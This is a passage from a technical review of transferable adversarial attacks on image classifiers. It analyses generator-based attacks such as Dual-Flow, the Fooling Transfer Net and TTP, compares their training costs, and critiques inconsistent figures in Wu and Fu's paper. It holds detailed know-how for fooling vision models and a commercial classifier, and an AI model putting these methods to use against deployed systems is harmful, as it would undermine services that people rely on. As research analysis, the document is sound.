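In the second sum, $f_s(x)$ is the label the surrogate predicts for the clean image. The untargeted version of the attack replaces the target label with zeros and trains the generator to push the image towards the surrogate's least likely class.

On MNIST, this generator's images were classified as each of five target labels about as often as images from a generator trained for that label alone. But all these results are white-box, and Mao and colleagues list weak transfer as an unsolved problem.

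### Clipping leaves both kinds of attack the same images

A generator that redraws the whole picture seems to have more freedom than an attack that adds a faint perturbation. With a budget, it doesn't. Naseer and colleagues clip a redrawn image as follows:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\min\big(x+\epsilon,\; \max(G_\theta(x),\, x-\epsilon)\big)\Big)$$

The outer clip keeps the values in the valid range. Suppose a colour value in the original is 100 and the budget is 16. If the generator outputs 180, the result is limited to 116. An output of 95 is within the budget, so it stays at 95.

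Let $\delta_\theta(x) = x' - x$ be the resulting perturbation. Clipping guarantees that $\|\delta_\theta(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so the final output is the original image plus a bounded perturbation, however much the generator redraws.

I-FGSM clips its images to the same set, so a per-image attack could also reach any image that a direct mapping produces. Any advantage of the direct mapping must therefore come from which of these images it finds.

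On the surrogate itself, the order is fixed. Leaving aside the limits of the valid range,

$$\max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_s(x+\delta), y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_s(x+\delta_\theta(x)), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f_s(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

with every perturbation inside the budget. The left side is the best universal perturbation, the middle is the best generator, and the right side is a perfect per-image attack. The first inequality requires a generator flexible enough to output the same perturbation for every image. The second always holds, because the generator's output for an image is one of the candidates that the per-image attack can choose from.

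So a generator can't raise the surrogate's loss more than a perfect per-image attack does, but it can still raise a victim's loss more. Suppose two altered versions of a photograph are both within the budget. Version A gives the surrogate a loss of 9 and the victim a loss of 1, and version B gives them 6 and 4. A per-image attack that succeeds in its search will find A. A generator may output B if every parameter setting that produces A does worse on many other images. Generators would transfer better if such compromises were usually like B, but the algebra doesn't show whether they are.

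Redrawing the image affects training, although it doesn't enlarge the set of possible results. An untrained redrawing generator outputs something unrelated to the original image, so clipping puts most colour values at the edge of the budget, where they contribute nothing to the update. A perturbation generator with small starting weights begins close to the clean image. Redrawing can also blur the image, as it did for Baluja and Fischer, and after clipping this blur becomes part of the perturbation. Some of a redrawing generator's effect on a victim model could then come from smoothing, which has little to do with the surrogate.

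This argument doesn't apply to Baluja and Fischer's own generators, because they had no hard limit on perturbation size. Anyone comparing them with I-FGSM would have to clip their outputs first.

### Dual-Flow

*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds its generator from a diffusion model, a network that creates pictures by gradually removing noise. The model can also run in reverse, turning a picture into noise. In both directions, the network computes a velocity $v(x,t)$, the rate at which each value in the picture $x$ should change at time $t$. A clean picture is at $t=0$ and pure noise at $t=1$.

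The attack starts from Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text. *LoRA Weights for Dual-Flow*, the page with the trained parameters, gives the version as 1.5. The forward flow moves the photograph a quarter of the way towards noise in six steps, each of length $h = 0.25/6$:

$$x_n = x_{n-1} + h\, v_\phi\big(x_{n-1},\, (n-1)h\big), \qquad n = 1, \dots, 6$$

The reverse flow then starts at $z_6 = x_6$ and takes six steps back, with a different velocity that also depends on the target class $c$:

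$$z_{n-1} = z_n - h\, v_\theta\big(z_n,\, nh,\, c\big), \qquad n = 6, \dots, 1$$

Finally, the attack clips $z_0$ to the budget around the original photograph.

The parameters $\phi$ stay fixed, and $\theta$ starts as a copy of them. Without further training, the reverse flow would roughly retrace the path back to the original photograph. Chen and colleagues fine-tune the reverse flow to end at an image that the surrogate assigns to class $c$. They use LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They specify the target with a short text, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, so the generator can use what Stable Diffusion has already learned about that class.

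Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a training image, choose a target class at random, and run the forward flow.
2. At the current point $z_n$, estimate where the reverse flow would end if its velocity stayed constant: $\hat z_0 = z_n - nh\, v_\theta(z_n, nh, c)$.
3. Clip $\hat z_0$ to the budget, pass it through the surrogate, and compute the cross-entropy for the target class.
4. Update $\theta$ to lower this loss.
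5. Use the velocity from step 2 to move to $z_{n-1}$, and repeat from step 2 until the reverse flow is finished.

The estimate in step 2 makes it possible to evaluate the outcome with the surrogate at every stage, before the flow finishes. Chen and colleagues call the procedure cascading because each later stage starts from a point that the fine-tuned flow has already pushed towards the target. They prove that an update at one stage doesn't raise the loss at the next, as long as the steps are small enough and the functions are smooth. The proof covers only the surrogate's loss, so it doesn't guarantee anything about victim models.

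Their experiments give a better reason for the design. Ordinary diffusion training adds fresh noise to a clean picture at a random time. Variants of the attack trained this way succeeded less than half as often on other models, probably because they were trained on points that the fine-tuned flow doesn't pass through in use. Another variant, which penalised the flow for straying from its original path, also did worse than the version with clipping.

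Training uses the surrogate only in steps 3 and 4. To attack a new photograph, the attacker runs the two flows and clips the result, without a classifier or gradient. Earlier attacks with diffusion models still followed a classifier's gradient for each new image, so they were per-image attacks.

Dual-Flow, which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, transferred far more often than the per-image attacks they tested it against. Unlike those attacks and the earlier generators, it uses a model pretrained on a very large collection of images. Any gain over I-FGSM could therefore come entirely from the pretraining rather than the direct mapping.

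### Training cost and cost per image

Training a generator can take hours, but the trained generator then produces each adversarial example quickly. Baluja and Fischer trained theirs in hours for ImageNet, while the classifier they attacked took weeks to train. Mao and colleagues needed half an hour on two graphics processors for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Once trained, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image, whereas the strongest per-image attack of the time could take several minutes. The trained generators were also the fastest attacks to run in *GENADA* (2026), which covers attacks on time-series classifiers.

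The number of images at which a generator begins to save computation is

$$n^* = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{cost of a per-image attack} - \text{cost of one pass through the generator}}$$

Baluja and Fischer trained each ImageNet generator for 6,400 steps on 20 images at a time, which takes 128,000 gradients through the surrogate. Ten-step I-FGSM could attack 12,800 images with the same number of gradients. The true break-even point is higher, because this count leaves out the generator's own computation, and each target class needs another generator. Compared with an attack that uses 100 gradients per image, like the smoothed attack of Wu and colleagues, the break-even point would be roughly a tenth as high.

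Dual-Flow trains for 50,000 steps on eight images at a time, which requires at least 400,000 surrogate gradients. I-FGSM, at ten gradients per image, could attack 40,000 images with that many, though one Dual-Flow training run covers many target classes. Once trained, Dual-Flow attacks each image with twelve passes through a network much larger than ResNet-50. That probably takes more computation than I-FGSM's ten gradients, so speed is not a reason to prefer Dual-Flow.

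Training also takes data. *GENADA* includes generators that learned to reproduce the perturbations of a stronger attack. On a small dataset, the weaker generators had a much lower success rate than that attack.

These gradient counts matter for any comparison of transfer. Tests often use about 1,000 images, as Wang and colleagues' benchmark does. Spread over that many images, Baluja and Fischer's 128,000 gradients come to 128 per image and Dual-Flow's to at least 400, while I-FGSM uses ten. Running plain I-FGSM for more steps would be a poor way to use the extra gradients, since more steps tend to overfit the surrogate. A fairer comparison would be with a per-image attack that used them to average gradients over altered copies of the image.

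## The argument that a direct mapping depends less on one model's boundary

A direct mapping might transfer better if the generator learns something more general than the shortest way across the surrogate's decision boundary. *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (Wu and Fu, 2019) makes this argument for targeted attacks. Wu and Fu trained a generator to alter any photograph so that the convolutional network VGG19 would classify it as a starfish, and reported that other classifiers labelled most of these images "starfish" too. Those success rates are far higher than other targeted attacks achieved at the time. But their own results suggest that the training objective contributed more than the mapping, and some of their figures don't agree with each other.

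### The argument from curvature

Some per-image attacks look for the smallest perturbation that produces the label they want:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f_s(x+\delta) = y^t$$

The shortest line from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle, so the direction of $\delta^*$ depends on how the surrogate's boundary is oriented at the nearest point. Wu and Fu accept that different models have similar boundaries, but argue that the curvature can't be the same. The smallest perturbation that crosses the surrogate's boundary may therefore fail to cross another model's, unless the attacker enlarges the perturbation.

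They propose aiming at an image instead of a boundary. The attacker first makes a picture $I_{lf}$ that many classifiers call a starfish, then looks for an image that is close to the photograph in its pixels and close to $I_{lf}$ in the surrogate's internal activations $\phi_s$. In simplified form,

$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x', x) + \gamma\, \big\|\phi_s(x') - \phi_s(I_{lf})\big\|_2^2$$

where $d$ measures visible difference and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the feature-level loss. No boundary appears in this formula, and Wu and Fu conclude that the result is independent of the boundaries' curvature. They expect the adversarial example to inherit the transferability of $I_{lf}$.

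Nothing in this reasoning requires a generator, since an attacker could solve the same problem separately for each photograph.

### Fooling images

The picture $I_{lf}$ is a fooling image, a term from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). A fooling image looks meaningless to a person, but a network confidently assigns it to a class. Unlike an adversarial example, it doesn't have to resemble a particular photograph.

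Nguyen and colleagues produced their images with an evolutionary algorithm. It stored the best image so far for each class, randomly changed one of the stored images, and kept the new version if the network scored it higher than the stored image for any class. One variant changed the pixel values directly, and the other changed a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. CPPNs tend to produce images with symmetry and repeated shapes.

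On the ImageNet network AlexNet, the CPPN images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, while direct changes to the pixels reached only 21.59% after 20,000. The CPPN images often contained features of their class. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white.

Some of these images transferred. When Nguyen and colleagues showed them to a second network with the same design but different starting weights, it gave the same label as the original network 64.4% of the time. Between two networks with different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the rate was 17.3% in one direction and 20.7% in the other. The images were also partly specific to the network they had evolved on. Even when two networks of the same design agreed on the label, the original network was more confident 96.6% of the time.

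### Low-frequency fooling images

An attacker can also make a fooling image by starting with noise and following the gradient of the target class. The result is usually full of high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) attributes much of these patterns to layers that skip or pool pixels, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

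Wu and Fu reasoned that if this noise comes from the structure of a particular network, fooling images without it should depend less on that network. They made starfish images on VGG19 in six ways and tested 100 samples of each on four other networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a DenseNet) and on Clarifai, the commercial service that Liu and colleagues had attacked. The figures show how often each victim gave the target label:

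| How the fooling image was made | Four networks | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 1–2% | 0% |
| Random rotation, scaling and shifting before each step | 67–79% | 51% |
| Gradient steps on the strengths of waves that make up the image | 72–83% | 62% |
| Both of these changes | 78–83% | 67% |
| CPPN adjusted by gradients | 91–96% | 86% |
| CPPN adjusted by evolution | 0–1% | 0% |

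Four of the five methods meant to suppress high frequencies transferred far better than plain gradient steps. The fifth method's evolved images almost never transferred, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation because they came from the same kind of network as the most successful images and so should also have been smooth. Wu and Fu give no reason for this. Nguyen and colleagues found transfer rates of 17% to 21% between different designs, but they tested all 1,000 classes, while Wu and Fu tested only starfish.

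The methods also differ in more than frequency. Random rotation and scaling resemble the input diversity of Xie and colleagues, which also reduces overfitting to the surrogate. Olah and colleagues explain that methods that change the strengths of waves make high frequencies slower to appear but don't rule them out. A CPPN that contains sine functions can draw fine stripes if its weights are large. Wu and Fu don't report how much high-frequency content each kind of image contained, so the table shows that these methods help but not that low frequency is the reason.

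They speculate that low-frequency fooling images are closer to natural photographs, where training has made classifiers more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, thought their CPPN images contained useful features of the class but were still far from the training images. They suggested that a classifier's region for a class can extend well beyond the real examples, and that synthetic images may lie deep inside it. An image deep inside the surrogate's starfish region would be more likely to also lie inside a victim's, even if it looked nothing like a photograph.

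### The Fooling Transfer Net

To put the starfish's features into ordinary photographs, Wu and Fu built a generator that they call the Fooling Transfer Net. They describe the attack as universal, but by this they mean one mapping that works on every image, not a single universal perturbation. Like other ImageNet generators, it borrows its design from networks that repaint photographs:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph into a set of internal activations.
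2. VGG19 processes a low-frequency fooling image, and the attack records the activations in some of its later layers.
3. A small network uses the means and variances of those activations to compute a scale $s_c$ and a shift $b_c$ for each channel $c$ of the decoder.
4. The decoder normalises each channel of the photograph's activations, then applies the scale and shift.
5. Its last layers enlarge the result into the adversarial example.

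If channel $c$ has activations $h_c$, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, step 4 replaces them with

$$s_c\,\frac{h_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + b_c$$

If a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 14 is two standard deviations above the mean. With a scale of 3 and a shift of 1, it becomes 7. The pattern within the channel still comes from the photograph, but its strength and average level depend on the fooling image.

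Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{rep} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{tv}$$

The content loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ keeps the output similar to the photograph. It uses the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and which worked better for Wu and Fu than Euclidean distance. The smoothness loss $\mathcal{L}_{tv}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The representation loss pulls the output's activations towards those of the fooling images:

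$$\mathcal{L}_{rep} = \left\| \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \phi_s\big(I_{lf}^{(i)}\big) - \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{j=1}^{n_a} \phi_s\big(x_j^{adv}\big) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of fooling images and $n_a$ the number of adversarial examples in the batch.

This loss compares only the two averages. If the fooling images have an average activation of 2 and two adversarial examples have activations of 0 and 4, the loss is zero even though neither example matches that average. The objective is stricter when the attacker fits one image at a time, because the loss can then reach zero only if that image's adversarial example matches the average.

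None of the three losses includes the probability of "starfish", so any success depends on the activations the attack matches. Wu and Fu got the best results from late layers in VGG19's last convolutional block. Matching earlier layers made the output look more like the fooling image without giving it the features that determine the class. The smoothness loss complicates the explanation a little, because it encourages low-frequency outputs regardless of the fooling image.

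### Success on five victims

Wu and Fu trained the generator on ImageNet's training photographs and tested it on the validation set, with VGG19 as the only surrogate. They also ran a version fitted to single images, for comparison with per-image attacks. Distortion is the root-mean-square size of the perturbation, presumably on the 255-step scale that Liu and colleagues used for the same measure:

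| Version | Distortion | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to single images | 3.41 | 98% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| One mapping for all images | 5.68 | 92% | 88% | 87% | 91% | 86% |

These rates would be remarkable for a targeted attack with one surrogate. Liu and colleagues needed four surrogates to get 11% to 46% targeted success on a fifth network, at distortions of about 30. On Clarifai, 18% of their four-surrogate examples received labels close to the target. Wu and Fu report 94% on Clarifai with one surrogate and about a ninth of the distortion.

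The two Clarifai figures may not measure the same thing, because Liu and colleagues judged for themselves which labels were close to the target. Wu and Fu say that their fooling images received "targeted or related classes", but don't explain how they decided which classes were related.

Like Baluja and Fischer's attacks, this one has no hard limit on how much it can change each colour value, so its outputs would need clipping before they are compared with I-FGSM's. A distortion of 3.41 could come from changing 4% of the colour values by 17 steps each and leaving the rest unchanged, which would exceed the usual limit of 16.

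### The single-image version did better

The single mapping learned for all images did worse than the version fitted to single images on all five victim models, by four to eight percentage points, even though its perturbations were two thirds larger. This suggests that learning one mapping for all images is not the source of the transfer. Both versions target starfish features in VGG19, so that shared objective is the likeliest source of their success.

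The generator could still have mattered in this comparison. Wu and Fu don't describe how they fitted the attack to single images. If they trained the whole network on one photograph at a time, its structure could have restricted the perturbation in a helpful way. But the network would have learned nothing from other photographs, and learning from them is supposed to be the advantage of a direct mapping.

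Their test of the decoder supports the same conclusion. When they removed the scaling and shifting by the fooling image's activations, the results didn't change substantially, although training took longer and its settings were harder to choose. They found that the choice of layers and losses mattered more.

The generator may also have learned something close to a universal perturbation, adding almost the same starfish pattern to every photograph. Zhang and colleagues found that a universal perturbation can dominate a network's response to a photograph, so the generator could succeed without using much information about each one. Wu and Fu don't report how much their perturbations varied between images.

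### Matching features still involves the surrogate's curvature

Wu and Fu's objective does avoid one part of the surrogate, the final layers that turn features into labels. It doesn't avoid the earlier layers, which help to determine the shape of the boundary. To see this, suppose that the surrogate decides between "starfish" and the true label by a weighted sum of its features:

$$z(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x) + b$$

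The boundary between the two labels is where $z(x) = 0$. An attack on the label follows the gradient of $z$, while an attack on the features follows the gradient of the squared distance to the target activations $\bar\phi$:

$$\nabla z = \sum_k w_k\,\nabla\phi_k(x), \qquad \nabla\big\|\phi(x)-\bar\phi\big\|_2^2 = 2\sum_k \big(\phi_k(x)-\bar\phi_k\big)\,\nabla\phi_k(x)$$

Both are sums of the same feature gradients $\nabla\phi_k$, with different weights. The boundary curves because these gradients change from point to point, and the feature-level attack's path changes with them. In VGG19, several more layers come between the matched features and the label, so the decision isn't a simple weighted sum, but the boundary still depends on the same feature gradients.

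The argument becomes stronger if the victim stores the same features as the surrogate. In the case that Gupta and colleagues describe, the victim's representation is a rotated copy, $\phi_v(x) = R\,\phi_s(x)$. Rotation preserves distances, so

$$\big\|\phi_v(x^{adv}) - \phi_v(I_{lf})\big\|_2 = \big\|\phi_s(x^{adv}) - \phi_s(I_{lf})\big\|_2$$

An adversarial example that matches the starfish features in the surrogate would then match them equally well in the victim, regardless of where the victim's last layers put the decision boundary.

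Real networks may have similar features on natural photographs but different features on images optimised against one of them. The generator could find a faint pattern that produces starfish activations in VGG19 but not in a ResNet. An attack that matches activations can overfit to the surrogate just as one that targets labels can, and Wu and Fu's representation loss uses only one model's activations.

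Another possible explanation for the high success rates is that the attack moves the image further into the target region. The distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured suggest that a larger perturbation is more likely to cross the victim's boundary as well as the surrogate's, and an attack on the label that went equally far would gain the same benefit. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the objectives at equal distortion and equally high confidence on the surrogate. Wu and Fu's tables don't include success or confidence on VGG19 itself.

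The argument also doesn't apply to I-FGSM and its successors, which raise the loss within a perturbation budget instead of looking for the smallest perturbation.

### The attacks that Wu and Fu compared against

These were the reported rates for other attacks on single images, again with VGG19 as the surrogate:

| Attack | What it does | Distortion | Four networks | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
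| FG | Fast step along the gradient | 3.56 | 1–2% | 0% |
| JSMA | Changes the pixels that affect the output most | 3.21 | 0–2% | 0% |
| DeepFool | Searches for the smallest change of label | 3.98 | 28–34% | 1% |
| C&W | Balances small distortion against success | 4.55 | 2–3% | 0% |

None of these attacks was designed to transfer. Wu and Fu cite the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues and the use of several surrogates by Liu and colleagues, but they tested neither. The Fooling Transfer Net showed a large gain over attacks already known to transfer targeted labels poorly, but this doesn't establish that it beats a per-image attack that uses random transformations or several surrogates.

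The DeepFool figures are also hard to interpret. In its usual form, DeepFool moves an image toward the nearest wrong label rather than a chosen target, so it should produce "starfish" only by accident. Yet Wu and Fu count an attack as successful when the victim model outputs the target label, and they report a success rate of about a third for DeepFool.

Wu and Fu's comparison with a universal perturbation has the same problem. They report rates of 41% to 63% on the four networks and 12% on Clarifai, with a distortion of 16.25, but they also write that this method can't make targeted attacks. Either they counted any wrong label as a success, or they modified both attacks without describing the change.

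### Inconsistent figures

To compare fooling images, Wu and Fu trained the Fooling Transfer Net with four kinds of low-frequency image and reported a ratio of success to distortion:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{distortion}} \times 100$$

They give both the ratio and the distortion, so the success rate follows by multiplication. For the best fooling images, from the CPPN adjusted by gradients, the distortion was 5.21 and the ratio on Inception-v3 was 13.32. That implies a success rate of $13.32 \times 5.21 / 100 = 0.69$. Their comparison with a universal perturbation gives 92% for the same victim at nearly the same distortion:

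| Victim | Ratio | Implied success at distortion 5.21 | Reported success at distortion 5.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 13.32 | 69% | 92% |
| ResNet-18 | 13.39 | 70% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.13 | 63% | 87% |
| DenseNet | 12.23 | 64% | 91% |
| Clarifai | 12.11 | 63% | 86% |

Different training settings could explain part of the gap, since Wu and Fu adjusted them for each method. But a 9% increase in distortion would have to raise success by 18 to 27 percentage points to explain the gap.

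The ratios also support the claim about fooling images less than they seem to. The CPPN images have about twice the ratio of the images made with both random transformations and waves, but most of that difference comes from distortion, which was 5.21 for the CPPN images and 10.34 for the others. The implied success rates on Inception-v3 are 69% for the CPPN images and 66% for the others, and on DenseNet the CPPN images do worse, at 64% against 73%. Better fooling images may have allowed smaller perturbations, which would still be useful, but they didn't consistently raise success rates.

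Wu and Fu don't report the success of a Fooling Transfer Net trained on ordinary high-frequency fooling images, although their discussion mentions adversarial examples made that way. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the transfer depends on the fooling images' low frequency and how much on feature matching itself.

Wujunde (2019), in *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions*, a version of the same paper with unfinished passages, raises a more serious problem. It contains the same success rates with different distortions:

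| Attack | Distortion in the unfinished tables | Distortion in the finished tables |
|---|---|---|
| FG | 23.56 | 3.56 |
| JSMA | 24.21 | 3.21 |
| DeepFool | 11.98 | 3.98 |
| C&W | 22.55 | 4.55 |
| Fooling Transfer Net, single images | 4.21 | 3.41 |
| Universal perturbation | 34.25 | 16.25 |
| Fooling Transfer Net, one mapping | 7.68 | 5.68 |

The success rates for all seven attacks are identical in both versions, to the percentage point, on every victim. In six of the seven rows, the digits after the decimal point are also the same. New measurements would almost never produce that pattern. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an error in the first set that someone corrected by hand, but neither version includes one. At least one set of distortions must be wrong, so it isn't clear how large the perturbations behind the 93% to 98% success rates were.

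The unfinished text also outlines a direct test of the geometric argument. Wujunde planned to take 100 images made by C&W and 100 made by the new method, then count how many independent perturbation directions each set contained and how many of those transferred. Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar count to measure the space that two models share. The outline has blanks in place of the numbers, and the finished text omits the test.

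### What remains as a hypothesis

A targeted attack may transfer better if its objective is to match the features of an image that several models already assign to the target class, rather than to raise the target label's probability on one surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their feature-level attack fooled victim models whose labels differed from the surrogate's much more often than an attack on the surrogate's output did. This is the part of the argument worth testing, and it applies equally to direct-mapping and per-image attacks.

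The low-frequency hypothesis is separate and has weaker support. If fooling images transfer because they resemble natural photographs, using a real photograph of a starfish as the target should work at least as well, but Wu and Fu do not report this comparison. In *LFAA*, Wang, Shi and Wang (2023) trained a generator for transferable targeted attacks based on the opposite idea, that models are vulnerable to changes in an image's high-frequency content.

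The choice of target class also matters. Wu and Fu chose "starfish" because its features are distinct and models rarely confuse it with anything else. This prevents accidental successes, but it may also make starfish unusually easy to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues had much less success evolving images that a model confidently classified as cats or dogs, perhaps because ImageNet has so many similar breeds. A particular breed of dog would be a harder target, so a rate near 90% there would be stronger evidence.

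No one appears to have independently replicated the Fooling Transfer Net. Wu and Fu posted four versions of the paper between August 2019 and June 2022. They refer readers to their code for the network's details and loss weights, but give the link as "xxxxx". Another team could build a similar attack from the description, but would have to guess the settings used to produce the published results.

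## Which parts of a learned mapping could improve transfer

A generator usually differs from a per-image attack in several ways. It has trained on thousands of images, its loss is often different, its output may be smoother, and the generator or its surrogate may bring in knowledge from earlier training. Wu and Fu changed most of these together, so their results can't show which one mattered. Later experiments separate them better, and the largest gains there came from the loss and the surrogate.

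### Training on many images

Generator training favours adjustments that help on many images, and a simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the surrogate's gradient $g_i$ at image $i$ is the sum of a part $c$ that all images share and a part $r_i$ of its own:

$$g_i = c + r_i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

If the individual parts $r_i$ are unrelated, the length of their average over $n$ images shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. When each $r_i$ is ten times as long as $c$, their average over 400 images is half as long as $c$. A generator also receives the image, so it isn't restricted to $c$, but recurring patterns are the easiest for it to learn.

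Averaging over images still doesn't remove effects specific to the surrogate model. If averaging does help, transfer should rise with the number of training images and then level off. The content of the images should also matter little, as long as they contain the right kinds of pattern.

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* describes attacks on ordinary photographs using generators trained on paintings, comics or chest X-rays. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255, a generator trained on ImageNet changed VGG-16's label on 95.4% of photographs, compared with 88.9% for one trained on comics and 87.0% for one trained on paintings. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target, the comics generator had the highest rate, at 58.2%, compared with 52.6% for the ImageNet generator.

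Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a fuller comparison with five ImageNet networks, each serving in turn as the surrogate. They used one generator design and three losses: cross-entropy, a "relativistic" version of it, and a feature-level loss. These are the shares of photographs whose label changed, averaged over the 20 pairs in which surrogate and victim differ:

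| Training images | Cross-entropy | Relativistic | Feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.2 million) | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics (40,000) | 71.3% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| Paintings (80,000) | 66.5% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays (about 10,000) | 37.8% | 37.2% | 56.7% |

Training on 40,000 comics worked about as well as training on 1.2 million photographs. When Nakka and Salzmann trained on smaller samples of ImageNet, success levelled off at around 5,000 images with all three losses. Dataset size is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results for X-rays. The more probable reason is that X-rays contain too little of the colour and texture that ImageNet networks respond to.

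These results fit the idea that generators learn recurring patterns, and that a few thousand varied images contain most of them. They don't show that the training images are why generators transfer, because every generator in the table was trained on thousands of images. Making the perturbation independent of the image isn't enough by itself for good transfer. In the 2019 experiments, a universal perturbation made on VGG-16 had a 63.4% fooling rate on ResNet-152, higher than any generator's, but one made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 only 47.0% of the time.

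In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for the same property without a generator. They made targeted perturbations for single images with I-FGSM and with a stronger attack that adds momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients. When they added each perturbation to all the other images, the stronger attack's perturbations always worked on more images. The stronger attack also transfers better, which suggests that the two properties are linked. But this compares only two attacks, and random resizing could be improving both properties separately.

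Their own attack makes a perturbation work on different parts of one photograph. At each step it takes a random crop covering a tenth of the image, enlarges it to full size, and adds the same perturbation $\delta$ to both versions. It then minimises

$$L\big(f_s(x+\delta), y^t\big) + L\big(f_s(\mathrm{crop}(x)+\delta), y^t\big) - \lambda \cos\big(\phi_s(x+\delta),\, \phi_s(\mathrm{crop}(x)+\delta)\big)$$

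where $\phi_s$ is the surrogate's activations in an intermediate layer. The last term rewards perturbations that produce the same features whatever lies underneath them.

The stronger attack alone had a targeted success rate of 9.8%, averaged over twelve surrogate-victim pairs. Adding the crop raised it to 10.9%, and adding the feature term raised it to 15.6%. The crop is the closest equivalent to training on more images, but it contributed little. Most of the gain came from the feature term, which is also a feature-level loss, so we can't credit the gain to universality alone.

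Maximising the target's raw score instead of using cross-entropy was a simpler change and improved transfer more. Cross-entropy's gradient fades as the surrogate becomes confident in the target label, and the raw score avoids this. Over the same twelve pairs, this change gave 22.6% without any crops and 25.6% with the full method.

The content of the crops mattered here too. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the full method with cross-entropy succeeded against ResNet-50 on 39.4% of images. Replacing the crops with random noise reduced the success rate to 3.1%, well below the 18.4% that Wei and colleagues got without crops.

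### The loss

The relativistic loss changes cross-entropy only slightly. If $z(x)$ is the surrogate's list of logits, its raw scores, the generator maximises

$$L\big(z(x') - z(x),\; y\big)$$

so it gains by lowering the correct label's score relative to the clean image. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training data, *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports that this raised success on VGG-16 from 79.2% to 87.0%. Nakka and Salzmann's averages show gains of three to five points, except on X-rays. When they replaced the surrogate with a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the relativistic loss did worse than ordinary cross-entropy, at 50.0% against 59.0%.

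The feature-level loss is a bigger departure. Like the one that Jeong and colleagues use, it pushes the activations for the clean and altered images apart, here at one intermediate layer $l$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big\|\phi_s^{(l)}(x') - \phi_s^{(l)}(x)\big\|_F^2\Big]$$

where $x'$ is the generator's clipped output and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared differences over all activations. The formula contains no label. Nakka and Salzmann chose the middle of the network because early layers respond to edges and colours, which they found hard to disrupt within a small budget, while late layers respond to whole objects in ways that depend on the architecture and the task. Middle layers tend to respond to textures, and filters from different networks look alike there.

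As the mechanism predicts, the feature-level loss helped on victims and made little difference on the surrogate. White-box success was nearly always above 96% with every loss when the generators trained on ImageNet, but average transfer was 13 points higher with the feature-level loss than with cross-entropy. The feature-level loss also worked better against object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Four detectors had an average precision score of 62.7 on clean images. Generators trained on ImageNet reduced this to 14.5 with cross-entropy and 9.3 with the feature-level loss.

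The comparison kept the generator and training images the same, so it is good evidence that the loss caused the improvement. However, Nakka and Salzmann tried about five blocks of layers in each surrogate and kept the best, whereas the output-level losses had no comparable setting to tune. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the best layer was the same for every victim.

A feature-level loss doesn't always transfer better, though. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trained two older generator attacks on an ordinary vision transformer. The attack with a relativistic loss fooled twelve victim models 75.6% of the time on average, compared with 26.1% for BIA, which disrupts middle-layer features. BIA was designed for convolutional networks, so its choice of layer may have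 been a poor fit for the transformer. Nakka and Salzmann tested only convolutional surrogates.

### Matching real images of a target class

For targeted attacks, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, replaced the target label with real photographs of the target class. Their attack is known as TTP. Write $p(x)$ for the surrogate's outputs after a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The main loss pairs each altered image $x_i'$ with a random photograph $x_i^t$ of the target class:

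$$\mathcal{L}_{match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(x_i')\,\|\,p(x_i^t)\big) + D_{KL}\big(p(x_i^t)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero only if the two lists are identical. The generator minimises the sum of three terms:

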